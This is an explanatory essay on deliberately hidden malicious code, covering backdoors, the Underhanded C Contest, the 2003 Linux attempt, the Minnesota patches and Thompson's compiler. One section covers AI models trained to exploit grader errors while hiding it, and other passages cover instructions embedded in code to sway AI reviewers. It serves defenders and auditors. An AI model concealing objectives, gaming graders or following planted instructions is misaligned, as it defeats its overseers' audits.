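# Deliberately Hidden Malicious Code and the Limits of Source Review

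## Source code, reviewers and the difference a hostile author makes

Deliberately hidden malicious code is harmful behaviour that someone builds into a computer system that is open to inspection, and disguises because they expect people to inspect it. Security researchers have worried about the problem since the 1970s. It is most serious for open-source software, which anyone may read and which many people install because they trust that someone else has read it. The best-known cases are Ken Thompson's compiler, the entries to the Underhanded C Contest and the backdoor discovered in 2024 in the compression package xz Utils. More recently, AI researchers have begun to raise a similar concern about trained models, which can behave well when examined and may still pursue something their developers never wanted.

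The usual safeguard for software is source review, in which people or programs read the source code and judge what it does. Review can work only if the source code matches what the computer runs and reviewers have a fair chance of noticing a flaw wherever it occurs in the code. A hostile author can deliberately try to break both conditions, which honest authors occasionally break by accident.

### From source code to a running program

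A small login program might be fifty lines of source code, the text that programmers write and read. It asks for a name and a password, compares the password with the record on file, opens a session if the two match, and finally overwrites the password in memory with zeros so that nobody can recover it later. The program is easiest to review in this form, because its names are meaningful and its comments explain the author's intent. Even so, reviewers seldom read a whole program and mostly read changes to it. On a site such as GitHub, a developer submits a "pull request", a bundle of proposed edits to one or more files, and a colleague looks through the edited lines before accepting them.

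A compiler, which is itself a program, turns source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor can run. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) says that a binary corresponds to its source code if it always behaves as the source specifies, provided the underlying machine works correctly. He observes that in many security evaluations, evaluators examine the source code and simply assume that the binary corresponds to it.

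The assumption can mislead a reviewer even when nobody means harm. Howard (2002), in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work*, described code that Microsoft's programmers had written to wipe passwords from memory, much as the login program does in its last step. Compilers speed programs up partly by removing instructions whose results are never used. Nothing read the password's memory after the wipe, so the compiler removed the wipe. A reviewer would see the line that erases the password and approve it, but the password stayed in memory when the program ran. Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005), in *WYSINWYX*, named the general phenomenon "What You See Is Not What You eXecute" and noted that it can defeat automated source code analysis as well as human readers.

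Compiling is one step in the build, the process that turns source files, scripts and data into the software people install. For the login program, a build script might choose the compiler's settings, fetch a library that handles the password arithmetic, run tests and package the result. Any of these steps can change the binary without changing the fifty lines. A reviewer can read the script, but it is often in a language that few of the project's programmers know well, and some of the data files may not contain readable text. The finished binary is a long run of numbers. Specialists can translate it back into rough instructions, but the work is slow, and the result lacks the author's comments and usually the original names. Wheeler judges repeated close review of an industrial compiler's binary impractical.

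### Backdoor, trigger and payload

Suppose the author of the login program slips in an extra condition:

```
if password == "qzvtkmwhbrye" or is_valid(user, password):
    open_session(user)
```

Everyone with a valid password can still log in, but anyone who types the secret string can log in as any user. This is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that gives its author a power the system's users did not agree to. The trigger is the condition that starts the hidden behaviour, here the comparison with the secret string. The payload is the part that does the harm, here the jump past the real check to an open session.

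Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, build a formal definition around examples like this one. Besides a trigger and a payload, they require an input source, which supplies the value the trigger tests, and a privileged state, which is the elevated access the attacker gains. The input source may be a keyboard, a network connection, or the system clock if the author wants the backdoor to open on a certain date. The payload in the login program is a single step, but other payloads do more, such as running whatever commands the attacker sends.

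The trigger also makes the backdoor hard to find through ordinary testing. Testers try correct passwords, wrong ones, blank ones and very long ones. A trigger of twelve random lowercase letters is one of 26¹² possibilities, about 95 million billion, and a machine trying a million per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. An accidental fault that let in one wrong password in every thousand would probably show up within the first few thousand tries.

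Anyone who reads the source with any care will spot a condition that checks for a secret string, and its author will have trouble explaining it. Thomas and Francillon count a backdoor as unambiguously intentional when the code contains an explicit path from trigger to payload. A more careful author writes what looks like a mistake, such as setting aside too little memory for a long password, so that someone who knows about the error can overrun the space and take control. Thomas and Francillon call this a deniable backdoor if circumstances suggest intent, and an accidental vulnerability if nothing does. They hold that nobody can tell the two apart on purely technical grounds.

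In an older, more hopeful survey, *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) accepted that an author might disguise a malicious flaw as an accident. But they thought investigators should be able to tell the difference in practice, since hardly anyone writes a Trojan horse (a program that poses as useful while abusing its user's rights) by accident. That reasoning works for the secret string but not for the undersized memory, which careless programmers produce all the time. In that case, investigators have to look outside the code, at who made the change and whether they had a legitimate reason to make it.

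### Average case and worst case

Intent matters for detection even where the flaw itself would be identical. Landwehr and colleagues reasoned that if most security flaws are accidents, more code review and testing may reduce their number reasonably well. If the significant ones are malicious, they thought these measures much less likely to help, and suggested hiring more trustworthy programmers and putting more effort into penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They had no measurements to support this judgement. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham drew a similar contrast for cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify one another. Most engineers, they wrote, program Murphy's computer, where whatever can go wrong eventually will, but designers who face a hostile opponent have to program a machine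 whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

A small calculation makes the contrast concrete. Let a program have five parts of equal size, in which reviewers catch a flaw with probability 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. An accident is as likely to fall in one part as in another, so the chance that reviewers catch it is the average:

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.7

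An adversary who knows how often reviewers catch flaws in each of the five parts puts the flaw in the fifth, where the same reviewers, working just as hard, catch it 10% of the time. The chance of catching an informed adversary's flaw is therefore the lowest of the five rates, rather than the average that applies to accidental flaws.

It follows that the two threats call for different spending, as a few variations on the example show.

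| Change to the review | Random flaw caught | Informed adversary's flaw caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% |
| Make the four strong parts perfect | 82% | 10% |
| Raise the weak part from 0.1 to 0.5 | 78% | 50% |
| Spread the same total evenly, 0.7 in each part | 70% | 70% |

A team that measured its success by the share of ordinary bugs it caught would choose to perfect the four strong parts, which would gain it nothing against the adversary. Spreading the effort evenly looks pointless by that measure, but it makes the adversary's flaw seven times as likely to be found.

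The adversary's advantage depends on knowing where review is weak. An adversary who doesn't know can only guess, and again faces the 70% chance of detection. One who identifies the weak part half the time and guesses otherwise faces a 40% chance. In open projects, however, this knowledge is easy to get, because the record of who commented on which file is often public.

### Where real review is thin

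Researchers have used those public records to measure how reviewers spread their attention. *Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) analyses 502,931 sets of changes from Qt and Eclipse, two large software communities. Reviews drew comments 16.61% of the time when a change touched only production code (the code that does the program's work), 12.52% when it touched only test code, and 5.87% when it touched only build files. Other findings in the study suggest that the lack of comments on build files doesn't mean the files were fine. Comments on build files were more likely to report a defect than earlier studies had found for production and test code, and eight of the nine developers interviewed mentioned a lack of interest in build technology and a lack of knowledge about it. Projects also rarely test their build files systematically, so review may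 be the only check on them.

Attention varies even among files of the same kind. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change spanning five files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. About half the participants saw the two bugs in swapped positions. One bug was a discount rule that skipped a class of customers, and 34 of the 56 participants who saw it in the first file found it, compared with 18 of the 50 who saw it in the last. Position had no significant effect on whether participants found the other bug, a missing instruction that let the program run on into the wrong case, so the result is only suggestive. Still, review tools usually list files alphabetically, and the experimenters moved the bugs by renaming the files, which anyone who submits code can do. When asked, most participants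 did not think that position had affected them.

The effect looks smaller in a larger study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), which traced files from 330,343 pull requests and checked which of them later needed a bug fix. The share rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. This modest difference may partly reflect which kinds of files come late in the alphabet. The size of the change seemed to matter more for attention. Each extra file cut the odds that a given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to roughly 60% for ten extra files. An author chooses both the size of a change and the names of its files. Rahman and colleagues also warn against treating comments as protection, because files with more comments were no less likely to need fixing later.

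Fregnan and colleagues planted their two bugs on purpose, but chose ones that resemble common programming mistakes. None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch a flaw that a hostile author has tried to hide. They do establish that real review is stronger in some parts than in others, and that outsiders can identify the strong and weak parts.

Adding reviewers helps to the extent that they miss different flaws. If a second reviewer with the same five catch rates works independently of the first, the pair catch 82% of random flaws and 19% of the adversary's. If the second misses exactly what the first missed, the figures stay at 70% and 10%. This matters as AI systems are increasingly used as reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents supersede human inspection, recommends running several agents, potentially on different models, and requiring them to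 agree. It also acknowledges that when one family of models both writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. A hostile author can also embed instructions in the submitted code that sway the reviewing agent's judgement, and no complete defence against this exists.

### Trained models

With a trained AI model the difficulty starts earlier, because there is no source code for its behaviour. Its developers write ordinary source code for training and collect data, such as a large body of text. The training code repeatedly runs the data through a neural network and adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, until the outputs score well. A reviewer can read the training code and sample the data, but the same code can produce a model that behaves well or badly depending on the data, and a large model has billions of weights. The weights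 are more like a binary for which nobody ever wrote the source than like the login program, which had fifty lines setting out what it was supposed to do. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that a network's individual neurons rarely correspond cleanly to concepts people can understand.

A backdoor in a model can work much as it does in the login program, with a phrase in the user's message as the trigger. Researchers also look for a broader problem called a hidden objective, which is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not reveal. A hidden objective is planted if a person or another system put it there on purpose. As an exercise, Anthropic's researchers planted one by training a model to seek high scores from the system that grades its answers, even by exploiting errors in the grading,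 and not to reveal that it was doing so. They then had other teams carry out an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has objectives its developers do not want.

A hidden objective is emergent if it arises from ordinary training without anyone intending it. One example would be a model that learned to seek high grades without being taught to, which would look fine on every test where good grades and good conduct coincide. Someone who plants an objective can study the developers' checks and choose a trigger they will miss, so the worst-case figure applies. Nobody chooses where an emergent objective is hidden, so it would have the average-case odds of discovery, like any other accident, unless training itself tends to leave flaws where the checks are weakest.

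## How malicious code is written to look like an honest mistake

Someone who plants a flaw in ordinary source code can choose where it goes and what it will look like if anyone finds it. If it resembles a common mistake, reviewers may overlook it, and if one does ask about it, the author can apologise, correct it and go on contributing. Programmers have competed to write such flaws in the Underhanded C Contest since 2005. People have also tried to get them into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on billions of devices. An intruder on a server made one attempt, and two university researchers made another.

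### A contest for deniable sabotage

Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, founded the Underhanded C Contest. The C language gives programmers direct control over memory and does little to stop them misusing it. The contest's *FAQ* traces the idea to a competition that Daniel Horn held in the autumn of 2004, around the US presidential election. Horn's *The Obfuscated V contest* (2004) asked for a program that seemed to count votes correctly but favoured one candidate, either always or only on election day, 2 November. The rules required date-dependent programs to count correctly on 1 November, when the judges would run them. Craver was impressed that a program that only counts characters in a file could escape testing by failing on a single day.

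Each round of Craver's contest sets a small practical task, which an entry must perform while covertly doing something harmful. The scoring rules in the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2015 Challenge* (2015) favour short, readable programs, because long ones offer more places to hide things. Entrants gain points if the flaw, once discovered, is "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error", and if it looks harmless in an editor that colours different parts of the code. Visual tricks, such as using the letter l to pass for the digit 1, count as much as tricks that exploit the machine's inner workings. Irony earns extra points, for instance when the error is in the code that checks for errors.

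Entrants in the 2007 Underhanded C Contest had to write a program that encrypted files but left between one in 100 and one in 10,000 easy to crack. The winner, Emmanuel Colbus, wrote a program that read the clock before and after encrypting, apparently to report how long the job had taken. He had declared the clock function as taking no input, when it needs a memory address where it can write the time (Underhanded C Contest, 2007). Without one, the function used whatever came next in memory as the address and overwrote a one-byte switch that controlled extra output for tracing faults (debugging). About one time in 256, this turned debugging on and the program printed the secret key. The program had already closed its normal output channel, so the key went into the encrypted file, surrounded by random filler. Switching debugging on to investigate would have made the fault disappear.

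The following year's task was to black out parts of an image so that somebody could still recover them. John Meacham won with a 55-line program for a format that writes each pixel's brightness as an ordinary decimal number. His program replaced every digit in the blacked-out area with a zero, so a dark pixel with the value 7 became 0 and a bright one with the value 255 became 000. Both display as black, but anyone with the file can count the zeros to tell dark pixels from bright ones, and so ink from paper on a scanned page.

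Meacham's flaw has no trigger and leaks something from every image, but an ordinary test would miss it because people check a blacked-out picture by looking at it. The Underhanded C Contest (2008) drew the general principle "make the common case evil, and the uncommon case wrong" from another of that year's entries, by Linus Åkesson. Åkesson's program included code that was supposedly for a rare type of image with finer gradations of colour. The program failed completely on those images, and that code made it leak information from common ones.

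### Faking a warhead

Åkesson entered again in 2015 and won. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons, helped design that year's challenge around a real problem in arms control. Two countries agree to destroy warheads, and each wants proof that the other is not destroying fakes. A scan of a warhead's gamma rays would prove it was real, but would also reveal secrets of its design. The countries therefore build a detector that compares the scan with a reference scan and outputs only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write comparison code that consistently rejected fakes, except under unusual conditions that the host country could arrange.

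In *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson (2016) published his entry and invited readers to look for the flaw before he revealed it. The program has 66 lines in three files. It receives each scan as a list of gamma-ray counts, one for each energy level. The main file checks that the object under test is radioactive enough overall, then smooths both scans to bring out their peaks. It passes them to a second file, which calculates how well the peaks line up. This is a respectable way to compare such scans, and Åkesson cited a chemistry paper for it in the documentation.

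Both files refer to the numbers by the same type name, `float_t`. A type determines how many bytes of memory a number occupies and how the program interprets them. The two files take their definition of it from different places:

```
match.h               typedef double float_t;    8 bytes
match.c               includes match.h           so 8 bytes
spectral_contrast.c   includes math.h            so 4 bytes
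```

The main file, `match.c`, includes `match.h`, a header that holds definitions for other files to share. The comparison file includes the standard mathematics header instead of `match.h`, with a comment that the program needs square roots. On most machines, the mathematics header also defines `float_t` as a four-byte number.

Each file looks correct when read alone. The main file uses eight-byte numbers throughout, and the comparison file performs a textbook calculation on a standard type. The compiler doesn't report the mismatch because it compiles each C file separately, and the linker, which joins the compiled files, normally matches functions by name without comparing their types. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to check where each file gets its definition of `float_t`, and nothing in either file suggests doing so.

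Suppose a scan has 1,000 numbers, which take up 8,000 bytes. The comparison file reads 1,000 four-byte numbers, so it stops at byte 4,000 and never reaches the right-hand half of the scan.

It also misreads the half that it covers, treating each eight-byte number as two four-byte ones. Åkesson reasoned that gamma-ray counts are whole numbers, probably well below a million. An eight-byte number stores a value of that size entirely in its upper four bytes. The lower four are zeros in every scan, so they don't affect the comparison. The upper four bytes, read as a separate number, give a value that grows roughly as the eighth root of the original, because the two formats split their bits differently between a number's scale and its digits. For example, 10 becomes about 2.6 and 1,000 becomes about 4.5. Peaks that differ by a factor of 100 now differ by less than a factor of two, so the comparison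 depends almost entirely on where the peaks are rather than how high they are.

A country that wants to keep its plutonium can therefore leave a little in the fake, enough to produce peaks in the right places, and add another radioactive material whose peaks fall in the right-hand half. The added material satisfies the check on total radioactivity, which is in the main file and reads the whole scan correctly, and the comparison ignores that material. Åkesson tested 1,000 crude forgeries, each made of 10% genuine material and 90% a random substitute. Many failed, but a forger can test mixtures in private and present the best one. Åkesson's worked example passes at any threshold up to 0.72, and his documentation recommends 0.6.

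*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) notes that a reader who misses the type confusion will find nothing else in the code that looks even slightly suspicious. The programmer could also plausibly claim to have forgotten to include a header, which is a common mistake. A mechanical rule requiring the comparison file to include the project's own header, as good practice dictates, would have prevented the flaw, because the compiler would have reported two conflicting definitions and stopped.

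The Nuclear Threat Initiative pointed out in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms control software. Inspectors had established ways of gaining confidence in hardware, such as taking apart randomly chosen devices, but nothing comparable for software.

### The stock of tricks

The 2015 contest drew more than 40 entries, and about a third of them used the same trick. When a program attempts an impossible calculation, such as dividing zero by zero, the result is a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Further arithmetic on a NaN usually gives another NaN, and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than something comes out false. Two lines that look interchangeable therefore behave differently:

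```
return score >= threshold ? 1 : 0;     a NaN gives 0, "no match"
return score <  threshold ? 0 : 1;     a NaN gives 1, "match"
```

A contestant who chose the second version needed a way for the host country to produce a NaN. Some assumed that the host could slip one into the data, which Craver rejected as unrealistic. Others divided by a quantity that the host could force to zero. C programmers are wary of division without a check for zero, so Michael Dunphy included a check. It was supposed to set a warning flag when something went wrong, but he had left out a single `&`, so it changed only its own copy of the flag. Philipp Klenze produced the NaN more naturally, by comparing the scans with a standard probability formula that breaks down once any count reaches about 1,700. A host could reach that count by putting a short-lived isotope or an X-ray device inside the fake.

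So many people independently thought of the NaN trick that reviewers could reasonably add it to a checklist. In 2007, two contestants also independently submitted the same misuse of a well-known shortcut for swapping two numbers. Checklists are less effective against new ideas. Craver shortlisted few of the NaN entries, and the winning entry didn't use the trick.

The tricks differ in what they rely on the reader to miss.

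| What the reader misses | Example | The ready excuse |
|---|---|---|
| A character | Josh Lospinoso (2015) wrote `sinf`, which calculates a sine, for `isinf`, which checks whether a number is infinite | A typing error |
| A definition somewhere else | Åkesson's two sizes for one type, and Colbus's wrong declaration of the clock function | A forgotten header |
| A limit of computer arithmetic | NaN, or Stephen Dolan's total (2015), in which one enormous number swamps all the others | An unfamiliar special case |
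| Information outside the visible result | Meacham's zeros | A simple program that works on text |

Tiny slips appear in real attacks as well as in contests, and one stray character was part of the xz Utils sabotage. A careful reader can catch a wrong character in the line where it occurs. A flaw that depends on a definition elsewhere is harder to catch, because the line under review is correct on its own. Most reviewers read only the edited lines of a change, so they may never see that definition.

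Craver also sorted the 2015 entries by trigger. Some went wrong when the scan had an unusual feature. Others depended on the state of the computer, so tests that vary only the input would miss them. Stephen Oman's program divided the counts by the length of the scan, so a host who set the clock back during the scan would make the duration, and therefore every count, negative. Sarah Newman and S. Gilles each wrote a program that misbehaved if the number of available processors changed partway through. Inspection experts told the organisers that they could not rule out such tampering, because the host country would have physical custody of the machines.

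Needing an excuse limits the methods a saboteur can use. Matt Bierner's entry contained an error message, supposedly in a foreign script, whose opening characters were also working machine instructions. Another part of the program ran the message as code and so reported a match. Craver enjoyed this but judged it very complex and ultimately suspicious. More elaborate mechanisms are harder to pass off as mistakes, so a saboteur who wants to remain a trusted contributor has to give up some of the more powerful tricks.

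### The Linux attempt of 2003

In November 2003 these lines appeared in a copy of the Linux kernel's source code:

```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

The lines of code in the 2003 Linux backdoor attempt belong to a function that programs call to wait for something to happen. They appear to return an error if root, the administrator account with user number 0, uses a forbidden combination of options. But the code has a single equals sign where the check needs a double one. In C, a double equals sign compares two values, while a single one changes the value on the left. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that the line therefore sets the user number to 0 instead of checking it. Any program that called the function with those options would gain complete control of the computer.

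The rest of the line helps to conceal this. The assignment evaluates to zero, which C treats as false, so the condition fails and the error on the next line never occurs. The attacker's program keeps running normally with its new privileges. Many compilers warn about a single equals sign inside a condition, but an extra pair of brackets around it suppresses the warning, and this line needed the brackets anyway.

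Developers kept the master copy of the source in BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so a server offered a duplicate through an older system, CVS. In *BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003), whose company BitMover handled the conversion between the two systems, told the kernel developers' mailing list that a routine check of the duplicate had flagged a file. Each genuine change in the duplicate carried a pointer to the matching change in the master copy. Three recent entries for this file had no pointer, and the master copy didn't contain the new lines. The entries bore the user name of David Miller, a trusted developer, who denied making them. One included an apologetic note about working on the wrong file.

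The check compared files and did not require understanding the lines, which proved harder. McVoy knew that someone had inserted them without permission, but he still missed the equals sign when he posted them to the list. Ten minutes later one developer remarked that they looked odd, and fifteen minutes after that another, Chad Kitching, recognised a probable backdoor. Kitching also noticed that the next line of the existing code would have overwritten the error value, so the inserted lines would have been useless as a check even with the correct sign. But everyone on the list had just heard about a probable break-in, so their speed is a poor guide to how they would have handled the same two lines in an ordinary batch of changes.

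Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and controls its official version, wrote that the change could not have reached a release. He would have read any emailed change to such a central file and wanted an explanation for it, and the developers who sent him work through BitKeeper did not use the duplicate. Theodore Ts'o, another senior developer, was more worried because he thought a company that built its own edition of Linux from the duplicate might have picked up the backdoor. He also described a better attack, in which someone forges an email from a trusted developer and hides a similar change among several plausible ones.

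Nobody has identified the intruder. The break-in is the main evidence that the change was deliberate, because writing one equals sign instead of two is among the most common mistakes in C. A known contributor who had submitted the same lines openly could have claimed it was a mistake.

### The Minnesota patches

Two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, submitted flawed changes openly, although under false names. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, proposed "hypocrite commits", their term for small changes that fix a minor fault and create a serious one.

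Wu and Lu started from the fact that many flaws arise only when several conditions are met. In a "use-after-free", for example, a program releases a piece of memory and then goes on using it, which can let an attacker take over if they have filled that memory with something else in the meantime. The flaw requires a release, a use, and an order of execution that puts the use after the release. A large program has many places where only some of these conditions are met, and no harm results. Wu and Lu's software found more than 6,000 such places in the Linux kernel. An attacker can pick one and submit a few lines that fix a real fault but also supply the missing condition. The reviewer sees a sensible repair, and the rest of the flaw is in code that the change doesn't touch.

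Honest programmers had already made mistakes of the kind an attacker could imitate. Wu and Lu describe an earlier one-line change to the kernel that released a device after an attempt to register it had failed. The change looked like routine cleanup, but another function already cleaned up after the same failure, so the kernel now released the same memory twice. The flaw remained for five years.

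To test the idea, the pair sent patches (proposed changes) to kernel developers in 2020. According to the Linux news site LWN, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sent five, using two invented identities. Three of the patches contained real flaws. Maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into each part of the kernel, accepted none of the three, though not always because they had spotted the flaw.

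In their paper, Wu and Lu presented the experiment as proof that the method is practical. Three rejected patches are weak evidence for that claim and for the claim that review works. In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, the researchers said they had designed the procedure so that flawed patches would never get beyond email. The experiment therefore ended before a maintainer could merge a flawed patch into the kernel, which was the event that mattered.

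The dispute was mainly about consent. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a group of security specialists complained to the conference that had accepted the paper that the study had experimented on developers as human subjects. In April 2021 the university sent more poor-quality patches, from separate work, and the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman announced a ban on its contributions. Wu and Lu (2021) then withdrew the paper, conceding that they had wasted developers' effort without the developers' knowledge or permission. An advisory board of the Linux Foundation, which supports the project, concluded that the recent patches appeared to be honest, but it had to re-examine 435 contributions linked to the university, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) summarised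 the board's recommendations, which included a best-practice guide for researchers who work with kernel developers.

The episode showed that deniable sabotage can also harm bystanders. Once the maintainers knew that someone at the university had disguised flaws as mistakes, they could no longer trust that other mistakes from the university were honest, and they had to recheck work by people who had done nothing wrong.

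### How often human reviewers find flaws

The contest shows that very short programs can hide serious flaws, but not how many of those flaws an ordinary review would miss. Its judges know that every program contains a flaw, and each entrant supplies a separate file explaining it.

Wu and Lu estimated that Linux maintainers catch only about 19% of the use-after-free flaws introduced by patches that involve concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once and in an unpredictable order. This was the lowest rate for any of the circumstances they examined, which also included rarely used error-handling code and code written by other people. The figure comes from a broader set of measurements, not from their own three patches, and the historical cases they collected were accidents. An attacker could still use it to choose where to place a flaw. Maintainers might miss more than 81% of such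 flaws if the attacker also disguised them, and fewer if the patches attracted suspicion for other reasons.

Anne Edmundson and colleagues ran a more controlled study, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013). They hired 30 developers to review the same small web application, which had known security flaws. None found all of the flaws. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. The last result suggests that these reviewers found more flaws partly because they were more willing to report possible problems.

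The reviewers in that study knew they were looking for security problems and had only a small program to search, which should have made the job easier than catching a real attack. But they were also new to the code, which should have made it harder for them than for a project's own maintainers, who know how its parts fit together. The study was not designed to measure how well people find flaws that an expert has disguised, so its results are better evidence about how thorough reviewers are than about how well they resist deception.

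Ka-Ping Yee's 2007 review of Pvote came closer to the hostile case. Pvote is a voting program that Yee kept to a few hundred lines so that experts could read all of it. Yee deliberately inserted bugs and asked security specialists to review the code. As in a real attack, the reviewers faced an author who understood the program better than they did. But the review had too few specialists and bugs to produce a reliable detection rate, and few projects can arrange for experts to read every line, since a program like the Linux kernel has more than 28 million.

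A convincing measurement would combine the strengths of these exercises. Skilled programmers would write the flaws and prepare excuses for them, and a large number of reviewers would review them alongside genuine changes without knowing which were which. Some reviewers would see a clean version of the same code, so that the experimenters could count false alarms as well as flaws caught. The reviewers would also have to agree beforehand to some deception, which Wu and Lu did not arrange.

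### What cheap AI review changes

AI models can read far more code than people can, and boredom doesn't affect how they read the last file of a long change. They can also follow a definition from one file to another with little extra computation, a step that a human reader of Åkesson's program would probably skip. His entry would be a poor test of this ability, though, because the code and its explanation have been on the web since 2016, and a model might recognise the program without being able to find a new flaw of the same kind.

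Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, scored 66 important packages from Debian, a widely used edition of Linux, on how easily someone could slip a backdoor into them. Their system looks for files that people can't read and changes that went in without review, and it uses language models to help decide, for instance, whether a change's description matches its contents. The most common weakness was in "community quality", which covers how carefully a project reviews changes and how easily a newcomer can gain authority over it. The team planted no backdoors in the packages, so the scores indicate where an attacker might succeed, not whether an AI reviewer would notice. Like the check that exposed the 2003 attempt, much of their approach concerns how a change arrived.

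A tool that searches for planted flaws should be judged by its false alarms as well as by the share of flaws it catches. Suppose a project receives 10,000 changes a year, one of them malicious, and an AI reviewer flags 80% of malicious changes and 2% of honest ones. It will raise about 200 false alarms a year, and fewer than one alarm in 200 will be real. Whoever reads them will find many honest mistakes, such as missing headers and unchecked divisions, and the saboteur's flaw will look like another of these. If the project corrects every flagged fault, it will remove the backdoor when it is flagged, but it will probably assume the author made a mistake and accept their next change.

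If a project reviews code with a publicly available model, an attacker can run the same model on a draft and revise the draft until it passes. If the model catches 90% of disguised flaws, and the drafts differ enough that each has an independent chance of passing, the attacker needs ten attempts on average, all made in private. Human reviewers are harder to rehearse against because every failed attempt damages the attacker's reputation.

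Cheap AI review should help most with the files people review least, such as build files, because even mediocre review is better than none. Projects can also keep some of their checks private, which makes it harder for attackers to test malicious code against them before submitting it. Because open projects keep their history, they can review old changes again whenever a better model appears. An attacker cannot have tested those changes against a model that did not yet exist.

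## Thompson's compiler and malicious code that is absent from the source

The flaws in the contest entries and the Minnesota patches were in the source code, where a careful enough reader could in principle find them. In October 1983, Ken Thompson gave a lecture about a backdoor that nobody could find by reading the source, because the source did not contain it. Thompson had created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, and the two had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the three-page printed version of the lecture, Thompson (1984) called the backdoor "the cutest program I ever wrote" and explained it in three steps.

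### A program that prints itself

Thompson began with a puzzle that he and his friends had set one another in college: write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. The obvious approach fails. A program that prints a stored copy of its text has to store that copy as part of its text, so the copy must include a copy of itself, and so on without end. The way out is to store the text once, with a gap in it, and use it twice. This one-line program in the language Python does so:

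```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half stores text under the name `s`. The second half prints that text, replacing `%r` with a quoted copy of the same text. A doubled percent sign prints as a single one, so the output matches the program character for character.

Thompson needed two properties of self-reproducing programs. Such a program is easy for another program to write, and it can carry any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with itself. The extra material in his printed example was a harmless comment, but it could have been a backdoor.

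### A fact that exists only in the binary

Unix's programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so they needed an existing compiler binary to build each new version. Thompson's second step was to show that information can pass from one binary to the next without appearing in the source. In C, the two characters `\n` stand for a new line, which the computer stores as the number 10. The compiler's source needs a passage that makes this conversion. In simplified form it reads:

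```
if (c == '\\') {
    c = next();
    if (c == 'n')
        c = '\n';
}
```

When the compiler reads a backslash followed by an n, it replaces them with `\n`. This looks circular, because the source code never gives the newline character's numeric value, 10. It works because the binary that compiles this code already contains the value and copies it into the new binary. The first time, the programmer has to write `c = 10`. After compiling and installing that version, they can change the line to `c = '\n'`, and from then on the number exists only in the binaries. Thompson thought this was as close to a "learning" program as anything he had seen.

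Errors can be passed down in the same way. Thompson's example was `\v`, the vertical tab, which is character 11. If a programmer typed 12 by accident in the first version, every later compiler would inherit the wrong value, and a reviewer who read `c = '\v'` would see nothing wrong.

### Why restoring the clean source does not help

In the third step, the attacker adds a few lines to the compiler that detect when it is compiling the Unix login program. The compiler then produces a login binary that accepts a secret password as well as the real one. The login program's source is unchanged, but the added lines are visible in the compiler's source, and Thompson expected even a casual reader to find them suspicious.

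Thompson therefore gave the backdoor a second trigger, the compiler's own source code. When the altered compiler compiles a clean copy of that source, it inserts both triggers and both payloads into the new binary. It needs the self-printing trick to do this, because it must supply the full text of the malicious code, including the part that supplies the text. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the result as the official compiler, and restores the clean source.

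Restoring the clean source code does not remove the malicious code, because source code has no effect until a compiler translates it, and the system's compiler is still the altered one. An administrator who uses it to rebuild the compiler and the login program from clean source gets altered copies of both every time.

The idea came from a security evaluation of Multics, an operating system from which Unix took many concepts, published in June 1974 by two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) explains how they arrived at it. They had shown that an attacker could hide backdoors directly in Multics binaries. Customers could respond by rebuilding the system from source, and the Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to supply the source for that purpose. The 1974 report pointed out that a backdoor in the compiler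 would defeat this remedy, because it could insert new backdoors into the operating system during the rebuild and preserve itself whenever the compiler compiled itself. Thompson remembered the idea but not the report's title, and cited an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell later gave him a copy, and he corrected the reference in a reprint.

The two officers only hypothesized the compiler backdoor, but they did test whether a hidden change could reach customers. They planted a disarmed backdoor in the copy of Multics that its developers worked on at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Their report briefly hinted at the backdoor, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

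### Running the original code

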